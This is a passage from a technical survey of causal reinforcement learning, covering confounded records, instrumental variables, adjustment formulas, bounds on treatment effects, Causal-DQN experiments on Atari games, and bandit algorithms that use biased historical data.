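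Schulte and Poupart also extend their result to some of the questions on Pearl's top level. A "what if" question, posed before anyone knows the outcome, is about what would happen if the agent did something other than what it chose. A player about to pass might ask, "What if I shot instead?" The decision to pass adds nothing to what the player already knows, so the answer is the average reward for shooting in that situation. The coach, however, can learn from the decision, because a player who is close and doesn't shoot must be injured. A shot by that player would have scored with probability 0, compared with 1/4 for a player picked at random and 1/2 in the records. Answering hindsight questions, which also take the outcome into account ("I failed to score; what if I had shot?"), requires more than conditional probabilities, even online.

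### When the agent's choice is not carried out

The argument assumes that the agent's choice is the action that produces the reward. Suppose an agent prescribes the pill from the previous section, which raises the recovery rate by 20 points, to a random half of all patients. Half of all patients are mildly ill and have a 50% chance of recovering without the pill. The rest are severely ill and have a 10% chance. When prescribed the pill, 90% of the mildly ill patients take it, but only 30% of the severely ill do.

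As before, prescribing the pill raises the recovery rate by 12 points, from 30% to 42%. But among patients with a prescription, 60% of those who take the pill recover, compared with 15% of those who don't. That 45-point gap is more than twice the pill's real effect, even though the agent generated all the data itself.

Schulte and Poupart's conclusion holds if "action" means the prescription, which is all this agent controls, but not if it means taking the pill. Severity influences whether a patient takes the pill, and the agent can't observe severity. The distinction matters if the agent's findings will be used in a hospital where nurses make sure every patient takes the pill.

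The agent can still work out the pill's effect with a standard method from causal inference. Prescribing raised the share of patients taking the pill from 0 to 60% and the recovery rate by 12 points, and $12/0.6=20$. Here the random prescription is an instrument, meaning something that shifts the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The calculation assumes that a prescription affects recovery only through the pill, which the agent can't establish just by prescribing more. (If the pill helped some patients more than others, the 20 points would be the average effect on those who took it.)

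*Compliance-Aware Bandits*, the 2016 response to Bareinboim's first paper, studied agents that see which treatment each patient actually took. It found that non-compliance can help or hurt such an agent. An agent that uses the extra information naively can lose the guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When the learner drops what the action depended on

The lemma requires the estimate to account for every observed cause of the action. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can draw wrong conclusions from its own experience if it acts on a cause it observes but leaves that cause out of what it learns.

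Some agents learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Predicting every camera image takes a lot of computation, so many such models predict only the reward that follows a sequence of actions. In one example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug whatever is there" therefore has an expected reward of $0.5\times1-0.5\times0.5=0.25$.

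Suppose the agent has learned to hug teddy bears with probability $p$ and grizzlies with probability $q$. In its own experience, the average reward after "forest, hug" is

$$\frac{p-0.5q}{p+q}.$$

If the agent hugs grizzlies and teddy bears equally often, this gives the correct 0.25. At $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ it gives 0.85, and if the agent never hugs a grizzly, it gives 1. Staying at home is better than the plan, because even an agent that always responds correctly to the bear earns only 0.5 on average in the forest. But once the agent hugs grizzlies less than about 36% as often as teddy bears, the estimate exceeds 0.6 and the plan looks better. More visits don't correct the estimate, because when the agent runs from a grizzly, the visit counts towards the average for running, not hugging.

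This error gets worse as the agent behaves better. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for a version of the example without the option of staying at home, and calculated what a perfectly trained model would predict from each policy's data. The predictions became unrealistically optimistic as the policies improved.

Their remedy is to give the model some variable that lies between what the agent observed and what it did. One candidate is the action it intended before random exploration sometimes changed it. Call this $z$. The model learns how rewards depend on both $z$ and the executed action, and then averages over $z$:

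$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(z)\,P(y\mid z,x).$$

If the agent intends to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, it intends to hug half the time. Hugging gives a reward of 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run but hugged to explore, so the average is again 0.25. The method works only if the agent explores, since otherwise it would never hug after intending to run.

In their experiments, the agent with the uncorrected model kept choosing the forest when it planned by exhaustive search, even though it was learning from the results of its own actions. In a simplified Pac-Man game, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less than planning with the corrected one. The Pac-Man result is weaker evidence about online learning because all the models learned from a single pretrained policy. Rezende and colleagues note that MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with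 a partial model, has features that reduce the harm. Their correction covers only changes of policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that they left other changes to the environment for future work.

### When past choices shape the data

An agent's earlier results can also affect its later actions. For example, an agent might set prices in a shop where demand is either high or low for two weeks at a time, with equal probability. Profit in the second week is 10 if demand is high and 4 if it is low, whatever the price. The agent infers demand from the first week's profit and raises the price for the second week only if demand is high. If it then averages its second-week profits by price, a high price appears to earn 6 more than a low one, although price makes no difference.

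Adjusting for the first week's profit removes the false difference, as the lemma implies. But it leaves nothing to compare, because the agent never charges a high price after a bad week. Occasionally setting the price by coin flip would solve this. The flips would change the price independently of demand, so they would serve as an instrument, as the random prescriptions did.

Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning: An Instrumental Variable Approach*, study decision-makers who repeatedly analyse past data and generate new data through their decisions. They show that this loop can worsen a bias already in the data, an effect they call reinforcement bias. They design learning algorithms that use instrumental variables to correct it.

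An agent's own data can be biased even without a hidden factor. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. An agent tries it once, stops if the reward is 0, and otherwise tries it once more. Its final average is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the expected average is 0.375, although the arm's true mean is 0.5. The bias arises because the agent stops collecting data after a bad result and continues after a good one. It isn't due to confounding, since every pull is an intervention. Pooling the pulls of many such agents would give 0.5, whereas pooling the records of many clinics like the one above would leave the bias in place.

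### What do the two sides disagree about?

Bareinboim and colleagues accept the central result, since their own lemma about deployed policies is essentially the same result. They object that learning by acting takes a lot of resources and leaves other sources of information unused.

They illustrate the expense by simulating a bandit with two arms over 5,000 rounds, where one arm's average reward is 0.1 higher than the other's. The agent splits the first $N$ rounds between the two arms and then sticks with whichever did better. Of the five values of $N$ they tried, from 100 to 900, 500 gave the lowest regret. Even then, the agent pulls the worse arm about 250 times during the trial, which costs it about 25 in reward. If the rounds were patients and each reward a recovery, that would mean about 25 fewer recoveries. Smaller differences take longer to detect. For a difference of $\Delta$ and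 $T$ rounds, the trial length that minimises their upper bound on regret is

$$N=\frac{8}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{T\Delta^2}{4}.$$

(The monograph evaluates this as 878 for the simulated bandit, which is the answer with base-10 logarithms. The derivation calls for natural logarithms, which give about 2,021. The bound is loose, so a much shorter trial does better in practice.)

The agent might avoid some of those trials if it could use existing records, or if it knew which variables were worth acting on. Bareinboim's group also applies causal methods to online learning itself. Zhang and Bareinboim's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* develops algorithms for an agent that must learn by trial which combination of treatments to use and what each decision should take into account. Schulte and Poupart agree that causal models can help in online learning. A causal diagram can show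 that some variables are irrelevant to a decision, and ignoring them leaves the agent with fewer situations to learn about.

Part of the remaining dispute is over what counts as causal knowledge. The monograph calls such knowledge indispensable for learning a good policy, which seems to contradict Schulte and Poupart, but it includes knowing whether the data came from watching or from acting. An online agent has that knowledge from the start, because its designers built it to set the actions itself. It doesn't need a causal diagram to learn the effects of those actions, and neither side says it does.

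They do disagree about whether an agent's choices can have causes that it cannot see. Bareinboim's example is a gambler whose drunkenness influences which bets seem attractive. Schulte and Poupart reply that people may not know what influences their choices, but a program's interface specifies its possible inputs, so hidden causes of its actions are unlikely. That is a good answer for a program that makes its own decisions and keeps all the information they depended on. The forest example shows that an ordinary program can fail to keep this information, since the part that learns may not receive what the part that acts used. The designers can fix that, because the missing information is somewhere in the program. They can't recover it this way when a person, like the gambler, makes the decision and the program only advises.

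## What can be learned from the recorded rewards of someone who saw more?

When a person made the recorded decisions, nobody can directly inspect what those decisions depended on. But the missing information may be recorded in another dataset or reflected in the data the learner has. The learner can then sometimes compute an action's effect exactly. Otherwise, it can compute a range that must contain the effect, although the range may be too wide to determine which action is better.

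### Adjusting for what the decision-maker saw

*Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of drivers who brake on icy roads. If a car's sensors don't register ice, a program can't learn from the sensor data whether braking causes accidents.

Suppose weather records later reveal which trips took place on ice. With invented figures, the combined data might look like this:

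| Road | Share of trips | Drivers who brake | Accidents after braking | Accidents without braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| icy | 20% | 90% | 10% | 20% |

Braking halves the risk on both kinds of road. But 7.2% of all trips with braking end in an accident, compared with 2.5% of the others, because most of the braking happens on ice. Back-door adjustment removes this distortion. It takes the accident rate for each road condition $z$ and weights it by how common that condition is overall:

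$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z).$$

For braking this gives $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times10\%=2.8\%$, and for not braking 5.6%. The raw averages weight by $P(z\mid x)$ instead, as they did in the clinic.

The formula requires that $z$ account for every hidden link between action and outcome, and that $z$ not be a result of the action. Each action must also occur at each value of $z$, which is why knowing the patients' ages would not make the clinic's records usable. But the learner doesn't need to see $z$ when it acts. For example, the 2.8% is the accident rate of a car that always brakes and has no information about ice. Wang and colleagues study this situation, where old records contain some factors that the agent won't see later.

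In a sequential problem, the learner makes the same adjustment at every decision, for the next state as well as the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues show that this can work even when the assumption of no unmeasured confounder is false. In their example, a hidden factor links the first action to the first state, and another links the second action to the second state. The reward depends only on the first state, the second action and some independent noise. Once the learner accounts for the first state, no hidden factor connects the second action to the reward, so ordinary reweighting is correct. It gives an expected reward of 0.9 for the policy that sets the second action to the opposite of the first state, the same as deploying that policy. (The monograph's printed reward equation has the first action in place of the second, but its tables use the second.)

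The graphical test behind this is the sequential back-door condition. It helps in practice because an expert can dispute a particular arrow in the diagram more easily than judge a blanket claim that nothing was left out.

### Following the action to its reward

Sometimes nobody recorded the hidden factor, but the records show what happened between the action and the reward. The pill from the previous section can illustrate this. It raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70% for mildly ill patients and from 10% to 30% for severely ill ones, and the two groups are equally common.

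Suppose doctors prescribe the pill to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and the records omit severity. In both groups, 60% of patients with a prescription take the pill, and 10% of those without one get it elsewhere. The recorded recovery rate is then 30% with a prescription and 44% without, so prescribing looks harmful.

Front-door adjustment splits the effect into two steps. Prescribing raises the share who take the pill from 10% to 60%, and severity does not distort that comparison. The learner then compares takers with non-takers among patients who had the same prescription. With a prescription, 38% of takers and 18% of non-takers recover. Without one, the figures are 62% and 42%. Averaging over the two equally large groups gives 50% for taking the pill and 30% for not taking it. Prescribing to everyone would therefore cure $0.6\times50\%+0.4\times30\%=42\%$, and prescribing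 to nobody would cure 32%. With $w$ for whether the patient took the pill, the formula is

$$E[Y\mid do(x)]=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\sum_{x'}E[Y\mid w,x']\,P(x').$$

*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) turns this formula into a weight for each recorded step, which existing offline algorithms can use when they train a neural network. On a pendulum-balancing task modified to include hidden factors, the algorithms did better with the weights than without. Computing the weights requires estimating probability densities, which takes far more data as the number of variables grows.

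The method assumes that the action affects the outcome only through the intermediate step, and that the hidden factor doesn't affect that step directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of patients who don't take their prescribed dose, but the second assumption is doubtful there. In the previous section's version of the pill story, 90% of mild patients and only 30% of severe ones took the pill they were prescribed. Among patients with a prescription, the gap between those who took the pill and those who didn't would then be 36 points, although the pill adds only 20.

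### Instruments and proxies

The random prescriptions in the previous section served as an instrument, and old records may contain one by accident. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. The first doctor gives the pill to 70% of patients, and 44% of that doctor's patients recover. The second gives it to 40%, and 38% recover. Dividing the 6-point difference in recovery by the 30-point difference in treatment gives the pill's effect, 20 points.

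This calculation assumes that the rota is unrelated to how ill the patients are and that the doctors differ only in how often they give the pill. If the pill helps some patients more than others, the result applies only to patients whose treatment depended on who was on duty. Even then, there must be no patients who would get the pill from the more reluctant doctor but not from the other. In a sequential problem, every decision needs its own source of outside variation, which must affect the next state only through the action. If Monday's doctor is also better at spotting complications, Tuesday's state will differ for reasons unrelated to the pill.

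A proxy is a noisy sign of the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* mentions comorbidity indices, which summarise a patient's other illnesses, as proxies for frailty. Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the hidden factor removes only part of the bias, but two proxies together can remove all of it.

Suppose everyone now takes what the doctor prescribes, and the doctors still treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Untreated patients recover 42% of the time in the records, because most of them are mildly ill, but only 30% of all patients would recover untreated. A nurse writes "mild" or "severe" on each file and is right 80% of the time. The file also shows whether the patient's previous visit went well. Among untreated patients the records might contain:

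| Previous visit | Nurse writes "mild" | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| good | 74% | 46% |
| bad | 56% | 34% |

The learner looks for a score for each note, $h_m$ and $h_s$, whose average matches the recovery rate in both rows:

$$0.74h_m+0.26h_s=0.46,\qquad 0.56h_m+0.44h_s=0.34.$$

The solution is $h_m\approx0.633$ and $h_s\approx-0.033$. One value can be negative because these are scores, not probabilities. Across all patients, treated or not, the nurse writes each word half the time, so the average score is 0.30, which is the correct recovery rate without treatment.

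The nurse's note must depend on severity and not on the treatment. Once severity is known, the previous visit must not help predict recovery or the note. The two rows must also differ in their share of "mild" notes, or the equations can't be solved. This last requirement is the simplest case of an invertibility condition. A small difference is nearly as bad as none, because solving the equations means dividing by it, which magnifies sampling errors.

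In sequential problems, observations from other time steps can serve as proxies. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use such a method to correct the rewards in a learned simulator when the records omit the context, but their transition model still averages over the contexts in which the original decision-maker took each action. Correcting only the rewards would not be enough in the shop, where the recorded chance of a full shelf after ordering on a full day is 0.9 but the true effect of ordering is 0.18.

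### A range for one decision

Suppose the learner has none of this help, and knows only that rewards lie between $a$ and $b$. The records still say something. Consider what would happen if everyone got action $x$. A share $P(x)$ of people got it anyway, and their average reward $R$ is on file. The remaining share, $P(\neg x)=1-P(x)$, got something else, and nobody knows how they would have fared under $x$, but their average reward would have been at least $a$ and at most $b$. Therefore

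$$P(x)R+P(\neg x)a\;\le\;E[Y\mid do(x)]\;\le\;P(x)R+P(\neg x)b.$$

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and they make no assumption about the hidden factor. Bareinboim and colleagues report that no method can narrow them for a bandit without further data or assumptions. Their width is $P(\neg x)(b-a)$, so they are narrowest for the actions that people took most often.

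In the clinic, where rewards are 0 or 1, the ranges look like this:

| Treatment | Share who got it | Recorded recovery | Range for the effect | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each range contains the true cure rate, but an agent that chooses the treatment with the best worst case compares 0 with 0.2 and picks treatment 1, the worse treatment. Treatment 1 does cure at least 20% of patients, but another treatment could still cure more.

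Minimising the largest possible loss, unlike the pessimistic rule, favours treatment 0, which is the right choice in this clinic. Treatment 1 could do as much as 0.6 worse than treatment 0 (0.2 against 0.8), while treatment 0 could do at most 0.4 worse than treatment 1. The rule's success is partly luck, though. Bareinboim and colleagues construct another clinic with the same records, in which the doctors assign treatments at random, treatment 0 cures nobody and treatment 1 cures a quarter of patients. There the pessimistic agent chooses correctly. Because the records are identical, no rule that uses only them can choose correctly in both clinics.

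These bounds can never show that one action is better than another. The upper limit for $x$ is the average reward if everyone who got a different action would have received the maximum reward under $x$, and no other action's lower limit can exceed that. So the ranges always overlap or at least touch. The bounds are more useful when the agent can also run trials, because it can use them to decide which trials to skip.

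### The causal Bellman equation

The same split works at every step of a longer problem. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2025, Mingxuan Li, Zhang and Bareinboim use it to derive a lower bound $\underline{Q}$ on the value of taking action $x$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$\begin{aligned}\underline{Q}(s,x)={}&P(x\mid s)\Big(R(s,x)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,x)\max_{x'}\underline{Q}(s',x')\Big)\\&+P(\neg x\mid s)\Big(a+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{x'}\underline{Q}(s',x')\Big).\end{aligned}$$

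The first line covers the times when the person in the records took action $x$, and uses the recorded reward and next state. The second line covers the other times, and assumes the lowest possible reward followed by a move to the worst state. The researchers prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution, provided every action appears in every recorded state. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, the 2026 follow-up, gives a version for continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints.

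The shop shows how the equation behaves. Its manager mismatches the order and the stock 90% of the time, and recorded profit is always 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation and its counterpart for the upper limit give these ranges for two fixed policies:

| Policy | Range from the records | True value |
|---|---|---|
| always match | 0.1 to 9.1 | 8.2 |
| always mismatch | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.8 |

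The pessimistic agent again prefers the worse policy, because that is the one the manager mostly followed. Rearranging the equation shows why:

$$\underline{Q}(s,x)=c+P(x\mid s)\Big(R(s,x)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,x)\max_{x'}\underline{Q}(s',x')-c\Big).$$

Here $c$ is the worst-case value in the second line of the original equation, and it is the same for every action. An action's score exceeds $c$ by its apparent advantage multiplied by how often the decision-maker took it. The method therefore tends to copy the decision-maker's common choices, which helps if the decision-maker was an expert but does harm if it was the shop manager.

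The ranges can also become very wide over long horizons. If all states are equally valuable, a policy that matches the recorded actions 90% of the time has a range covering 10% of all possible values, however long the problem lasts, so the absolute width grows in proportion to the horizon. When some states are much worse than others, the range widens faster.

Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 per step while the player is alive and 0 afterwards. In every state, the demonstrator takes a certain action 90% of the time and always survives it. The lower bound for always taking that action is $0.9/(1-0.9\gamma)$, which is 4.7 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 8.3 out of a possible 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. It stays below 9 however close $\gamma$ gets to 1, because the equation allows for the player dying at any step where the demonstrator would have chosen a different action. The upper bound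 stays at the maximum possible total.

The equation also assumes that hidden factors vary independently from step to step, but some, such as a patient's genes, stay the same. If a hidden factor persists and the outcome comes only at the end, the learner can rely only on patients whose whole treatment followed the plan. If each decision matches the plan 90% of the time, that is 35% of patients after ten decisions and 0.5% after fifty. The range would then cover 65% and 99.5% of all possible outcomes, respectively.

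### Causal-DQN and twelve Atari games

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates $Q$ from inputs such as screen images. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* adapts it to the causal Bellman equation. An ordinary DQN uses each stored step to update its estimate for the action taken. Causal-DQN updates the estimates for all actions, using the target

$$w(x)=\begin{cases}y+\gamma\max_{x'}\underline{Q}(s',x') & \text{if } x \text{ is the action taken,}\\ a+\gamma\min_{\tilde s}\max_{x'}\underline{Q}(\tilde s,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

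Here $y$ is the observed reward and $s'$ is the observed next state. Searching every possible screen for the worst one would be impractical, so the program samples some states at random and takes the lowest value among them. The sample can miss the worst case, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

The main illustration is the table-tennis game Pong. The demonstrator is a strong pre-trained program that sees the whole screen, while the learner cannot see the opponent's paddle or the score. Because the demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, central shots look better to the learner than they are. Causal-DQN learned to follow the ball and place shots in the corners, and it won by the maximum 21 points. The ordinary DQNs lost by more than 20.

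The researchers repeated the test on eleven other games, hiding parts of the screen in each. They compared Causal-DQN with a DQN that chose its own actions, a DQN that learned from the demonstrator, and a DQN with memory (an LSTM) that also learned from the demonstrator. Each trained for a million steps, and the scores below are averages over five runs.

| Game | Causal-DQN | DQN, own actions | DQN, demonstrator | DQN with memory, demonstrator | Demonstrator | Random play |
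|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 282.6 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 232.4 | 5.8 |
| Asterix | 2,587.0 | 650.0 | 429.0 | 479.0 | 3,080.6 | 210.0 |
| Boxing | 71.5 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −6.9 | 89.0 | 0.1 |
| Breakout | 131.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 219.2 | 1.7 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,658.0 | 1,192.0 | 1,076.0 | 1,116.0 | 1,280.0 | 811.0 |
| Gopher | 7,327.2 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 485.6 | 5,480.6 | 257.6 |
| KungFuMaster | 44,196.0 | 12,416.0 | 13,674.0 | 6,526.0 | 35,400.0 | 258.5 |
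| MsPacman | 1,747.6 | 1,191.6 | 881.8 | 787.4 | 2,316.8 | 307.3 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 | 20.8 | −20.7 |
| Qbert | 4,458.5 | 322.5 | 208.5 | 253.5 | 4,420.6 | 163.9 |
| RoadRunner | 27,414.0 | 1,154.0 | 1,168.0 | 484.0 | 16,560.6 | 11.5 |
| Seaquest | 980.0 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 164.8 | 1,412.4 | 68.4 |

Causal-DQN beat all three alternatives in every game, and beat the demonstrator in seven. It averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's score, while the alternatives averaged between 0.09 and 0.13 times. The algorithm clearly works in this setting, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from handling confounding.

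Throughout training, the program queried the demonstrator for its next action in a running game, so the learner did not work from a fixed record. The detailed version of the algorithm also takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The paper took its unlisted settings from the original DQN, in which $\varepsilon$ started at 1 and fell to 0.1. If that includes $\varepsilon$, random play supplied a substantial part of the data. Random actions are free of confounding and ensure that every action gets tried. They also lead to situations the demonstrator would normally avoid, where the learner can watch it recover. A hospital's old files provide neither random actions nor a demonstrator to query. The two DQNs that learned from the demonstrator could also query it, so a lack of live access doesn't explain their failure.

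The choice of comparison methods matters more. Causal-DQN favours actions that the demonstrator takes often, and here the demonstrator was very good, so the natural comparison is a program that copies the demonstrator's most common action for each visible screen. Another is an offline algorithm that is pessimistic about rarely tried actions but uses no causal reasoning. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes conservative methods, which deal with gaps in the data, from causal adjustment, which deals with confounding. The experiment included neither comparison, nor a DQN trained on the same demonstrations with nothing hidden. Any of the three would have helped to separate confounding from other reasons why a DQN might fail.

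A million steps is also a short run for a DQN. Wang and colleagues say human-level Atari play takes more than 100 million. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the DQN that chose its own actions usually began to improve only after about three million steps. Its low scores therefore show only that it learns slowly.

Results were more mixed with a second, mostly stronger demonstrator. Causal-DQN averaged 0.55 of the demonstrator's score, while the alternatives were near zero. Its Breakout score rose from 131 to 408. But in Boxing it scored −16.9, worse than all three alternatives, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the learner couldn't see. When the researchers hid the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. In Asterix it scored 586 against the demonstrator's 250,182, and two of the alternatives did slightly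 better. The researchers suspect that this demonstrator varied its actions too much for a learner that picks a single best action.

### Limiting how strong the hidden factor can be

The natural bounds allow the hidden factor to be as powerful as the data permit. An analyst may think that implausible. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, whose early work on bandits Wang and colleagues summarise, instead use sensitivity analysis, which asks how far the truth could be from the recorded average if hidden factors had only a limited influence. A common way to set the limit is a number $\Gamma\ge1$ such that

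$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{P(x\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-P(x\mid s,u))}{P(x\mid s)\,/\,(1-P(x\mid s))}\le\Gamma.$$

This means that knowing the hidden factor $u$ can change the odds that the decision-maker takes action $x$ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma=1$, the hidden factor has no influence on the decision, and the recorded average reward equals the effect of the action. As $\Gamma$ grows, the range of possible effects widens towards the natural bounds.

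In the proxy example, the doctors treat half of all patients, so the overall odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the correct limit is 4. The recorded recovery rate without treatment is 42%, and the true rate is 30%.

| Limit $\Gamma$ | Range for recovery without treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 31.5% to 56.5% |
| 4 | 26.3% to 63.8% |
| no limit | 21% to 71% |

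An analyst who chose 2 would get a narrower range that misses the truth. The analyst can't learn the correct limit from the records, because they don't include severity. But the analyst can work out how large $\Gamma$ would have to be to change a conclusion, then ask doctors whether a hidden factor that strong is believable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* suggests reporting results in a form such as "policy improves survival by 2–8% under plausible confounding", and acting only if the lower end of that range is above a set threshold.

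This approach fails for the clinic. Its doctors follow a strict age rule, so age moves the odds of treatment to zero or infinity, and no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough. The recorded rewards for treatment 0 are all zero, and reweighting them still gives zero, so every finite $\Gamma$ puts the treatment's recovery rate at exactly 0 instead of 40%. The natural bounds are wide, but they include the true rate.

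Sensitivity limits also weaken over many decisions, because the uncertainty in the weights multiplies. If a decision-maker chooses between two actions at even odds and $\Gamma$ is 2, the correct weight for one recorded decision lies between 1.5 and 3. For a record of ten such decisions, the largest weight the model allows is 1,024 times the smallest.

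## Can biased records speed up an agent's own trial and error?

An agent that runs its own trials can find the better treatment without any records. Old records may reduce the number of trials it needs, but if the agent ignores their bias, they can add far more trials than they save.

### Counting records as trials

Many bandit algorithms work by optimism. A common one is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In round $t$, an arm that has averaged $\hat\mu$ over $N$ tries gets the score

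$$\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N}},$$

and the agent picks the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries the arm and grows slowly while the agent neglects it, so every arm eventually gets another chance.

The obvious way to use old records is to count each one as a try of the agent's own. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this gives a valid head start if there is no unmeasured confounder. In the clinic, where there is one, it leads the agent to choose the worse treatment. Among 5,000 records, about 1,000 patients got treatment 0 and none recovered, while 4,000 got treatment 1 and a quarter recovered. The agent therefore gives treatment 1. As the agent's own results come in, that treatment's average falls from 0.25 to the true 0.2. But treatment 0's score consists only of its bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/1000}$, which doesn't reach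 0.2 until about half a billion patients have been treated. Without any records, the same algorithm would give the worse treatment to only about 300 of its first 10,000 patients.

More records would make this worse because they shrink the bonus further. In the monograph's simulation of a version of the clinic where the treatments differ by 0.1, the bias from 5,000 records lasted for almost all of the 10,000 rounds.

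An agent that suspects its records are misleading can test them by giving treatment 0 to 50 patients. About 20 will recover, although none should according to the records. The agent could then discard the records, but it would be no better off than if it had never had them.

### Capping the optimism

In *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), Zhang and Bareinboim proposed using the records only to limit how optimistic the agent can be. The agent first computes each arm's range, as derived in the previous section. It drops any arm whose upper limit is below another arm's lower limit, and tries each remaining arm once. It then acts like an ordinary optimistic agent, except that it caps each arm's score at that arm's upper limit.

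In the clinic, the caps are 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. Early on, both uncapped scores are higher than their caps, so each treatment's score equals its cap and the agent chooses treatment 0. It goes back to treatment 1 only if treatment 0's score falls to 0.4, which is that treatment's true recovery rate. The bonus is meant to make this rare, so the agent almost never goes back.

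The pessimistic agent in the previous section chose treatment 1 because it compared the lower limits of these ranges. Optimism is safer here because an agent that wrongly favours a treatment will try it and discover the mistake. In the other clinic with identical records, where treatment 0 cures nobody, the capped agent would also start with treatment 0, but would switch after about 50 patients.

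Zhang and Bareinboim prove limits on how often the agent will choose an inferior arm in $T$ rounds. If $\mu^*$ is the best arm's true average, the expected number is:

- zero, if the inferior arm's cap is below another arm's lower limit;
- at most $4+4e\ln\ln T$, if the cap is below $\mu^*$ (about 27 in 5,000 rounds and 33 in a million);
- roughly $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}(\mu_x,\mu^*)$, as for an agent without records, if the cap is $\mu^*$ or higher. Here KL measures how easily one can tell the two averages apart.

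They also prove that if the cap is strictly above $\mu^*$, no algorithm that performs reasonably in every bandit can try that arm fewer times in the long run.

The clinic lies on the border, since treatment 1's cap and treatment 0's true rate are both 0.4. The theorem doesn't guarantee a saving there, but the impossibility result doesn't apply either, and the agent saves trials for the reason just given. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated versions of the clinic on either side of the border. When treatment 1 was 0.3 worse than treatment 0, its cap was 0.3, and the capped agent settled on treatment 0 almost immediately. When treatment 1 was only 0.1 worse, its cap was 0.5, and the capped agent did no better than one without records.

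With rewards of 0 or 1, an action's cap equals 1 minus the share of all records in which someone took that action and received 0. The cap is therefore below $\mu^*$ only if that share is larger than the best action's failure rate, which means the decision-maker must have taken the bad action often and with bad results. Records of good decision-makers rarely meet this condition. It also limits how many actions can be ruled out. If the best action succeeds half the time, the caps can rule out at most one action, however many there are.

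Other kinds of data can do more. Suppose the records come from a trial that randomised prescriptions for a pill, and the new agent controls whether patients take it. The ranges can then separate completely. In the reverse case, the records come from a trial that controlled who took the pill, and the agent controls only the prescription. Zhang and Bareinboim show that both arms then get the same range, so the caps can't help. They simulated one example of each case, with 5,000 records, 5,000 rounds and 200 repetitions:

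| Records | True averages | Ranges | Regret, capped | Regret, no records | Regret, records counted as trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone else's choices | 0.66, 0.36 | 0.03–0.76, 0.21–0.51 | 0.47 | 17.97 | 1,499.70 |
| randomised prescriptions | 0.58, 0.74 | 0.48–0.61, 0.70–0.83 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 799.84 |
| controlled pill-taking | 0.20, 0.40 | 0–0.61 for both | 23.70 | 22.51 | 999.80 |

In the first row, each choice of the worse arm lowers the expected reward by 0.3, which means that the capped agent chose it fewer than two times on average, the agent without records about 60 times, and the agent that trusted the records almost every time. These results show how large the improvement can be, but not how often it occurs, because the researchers picked the averages to illustrate each case.

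### Treatment in several stages

The standard trial for multi-stage plans, such as the earlier one for alcohol dependence, is called SMART. It picks every treatment at random for a fixed number of patients, then adopts the plan that did best. Zhang and Bareinboim's 2019 paper *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* presents an algorithm that instead adapts as results come in.

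The algorithm tracks every model consistent with the results so far, within a margin for sampling error. For each new patient, it follows the plan that would do best in the most favourable of these models. A treatment's effect on patients with a given history doesn't depend on which plan chose it, so the algorithm can pool results from all the plans it has tried.

With $H$ stages, $D$ possible combinations of states and treatments, and a gap of $\Delta$ between the best plan and the next best, the monograph's bound on regret is approximately

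$$\frac{289\,H^2 D\ln T}{\Delta}.$$

This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, but it is very loose. For two stages with two states and two treatments each, $D$ is 16. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, the bound for 10,000 patients is about 3.4 million, although regret can't exceed 10,000.

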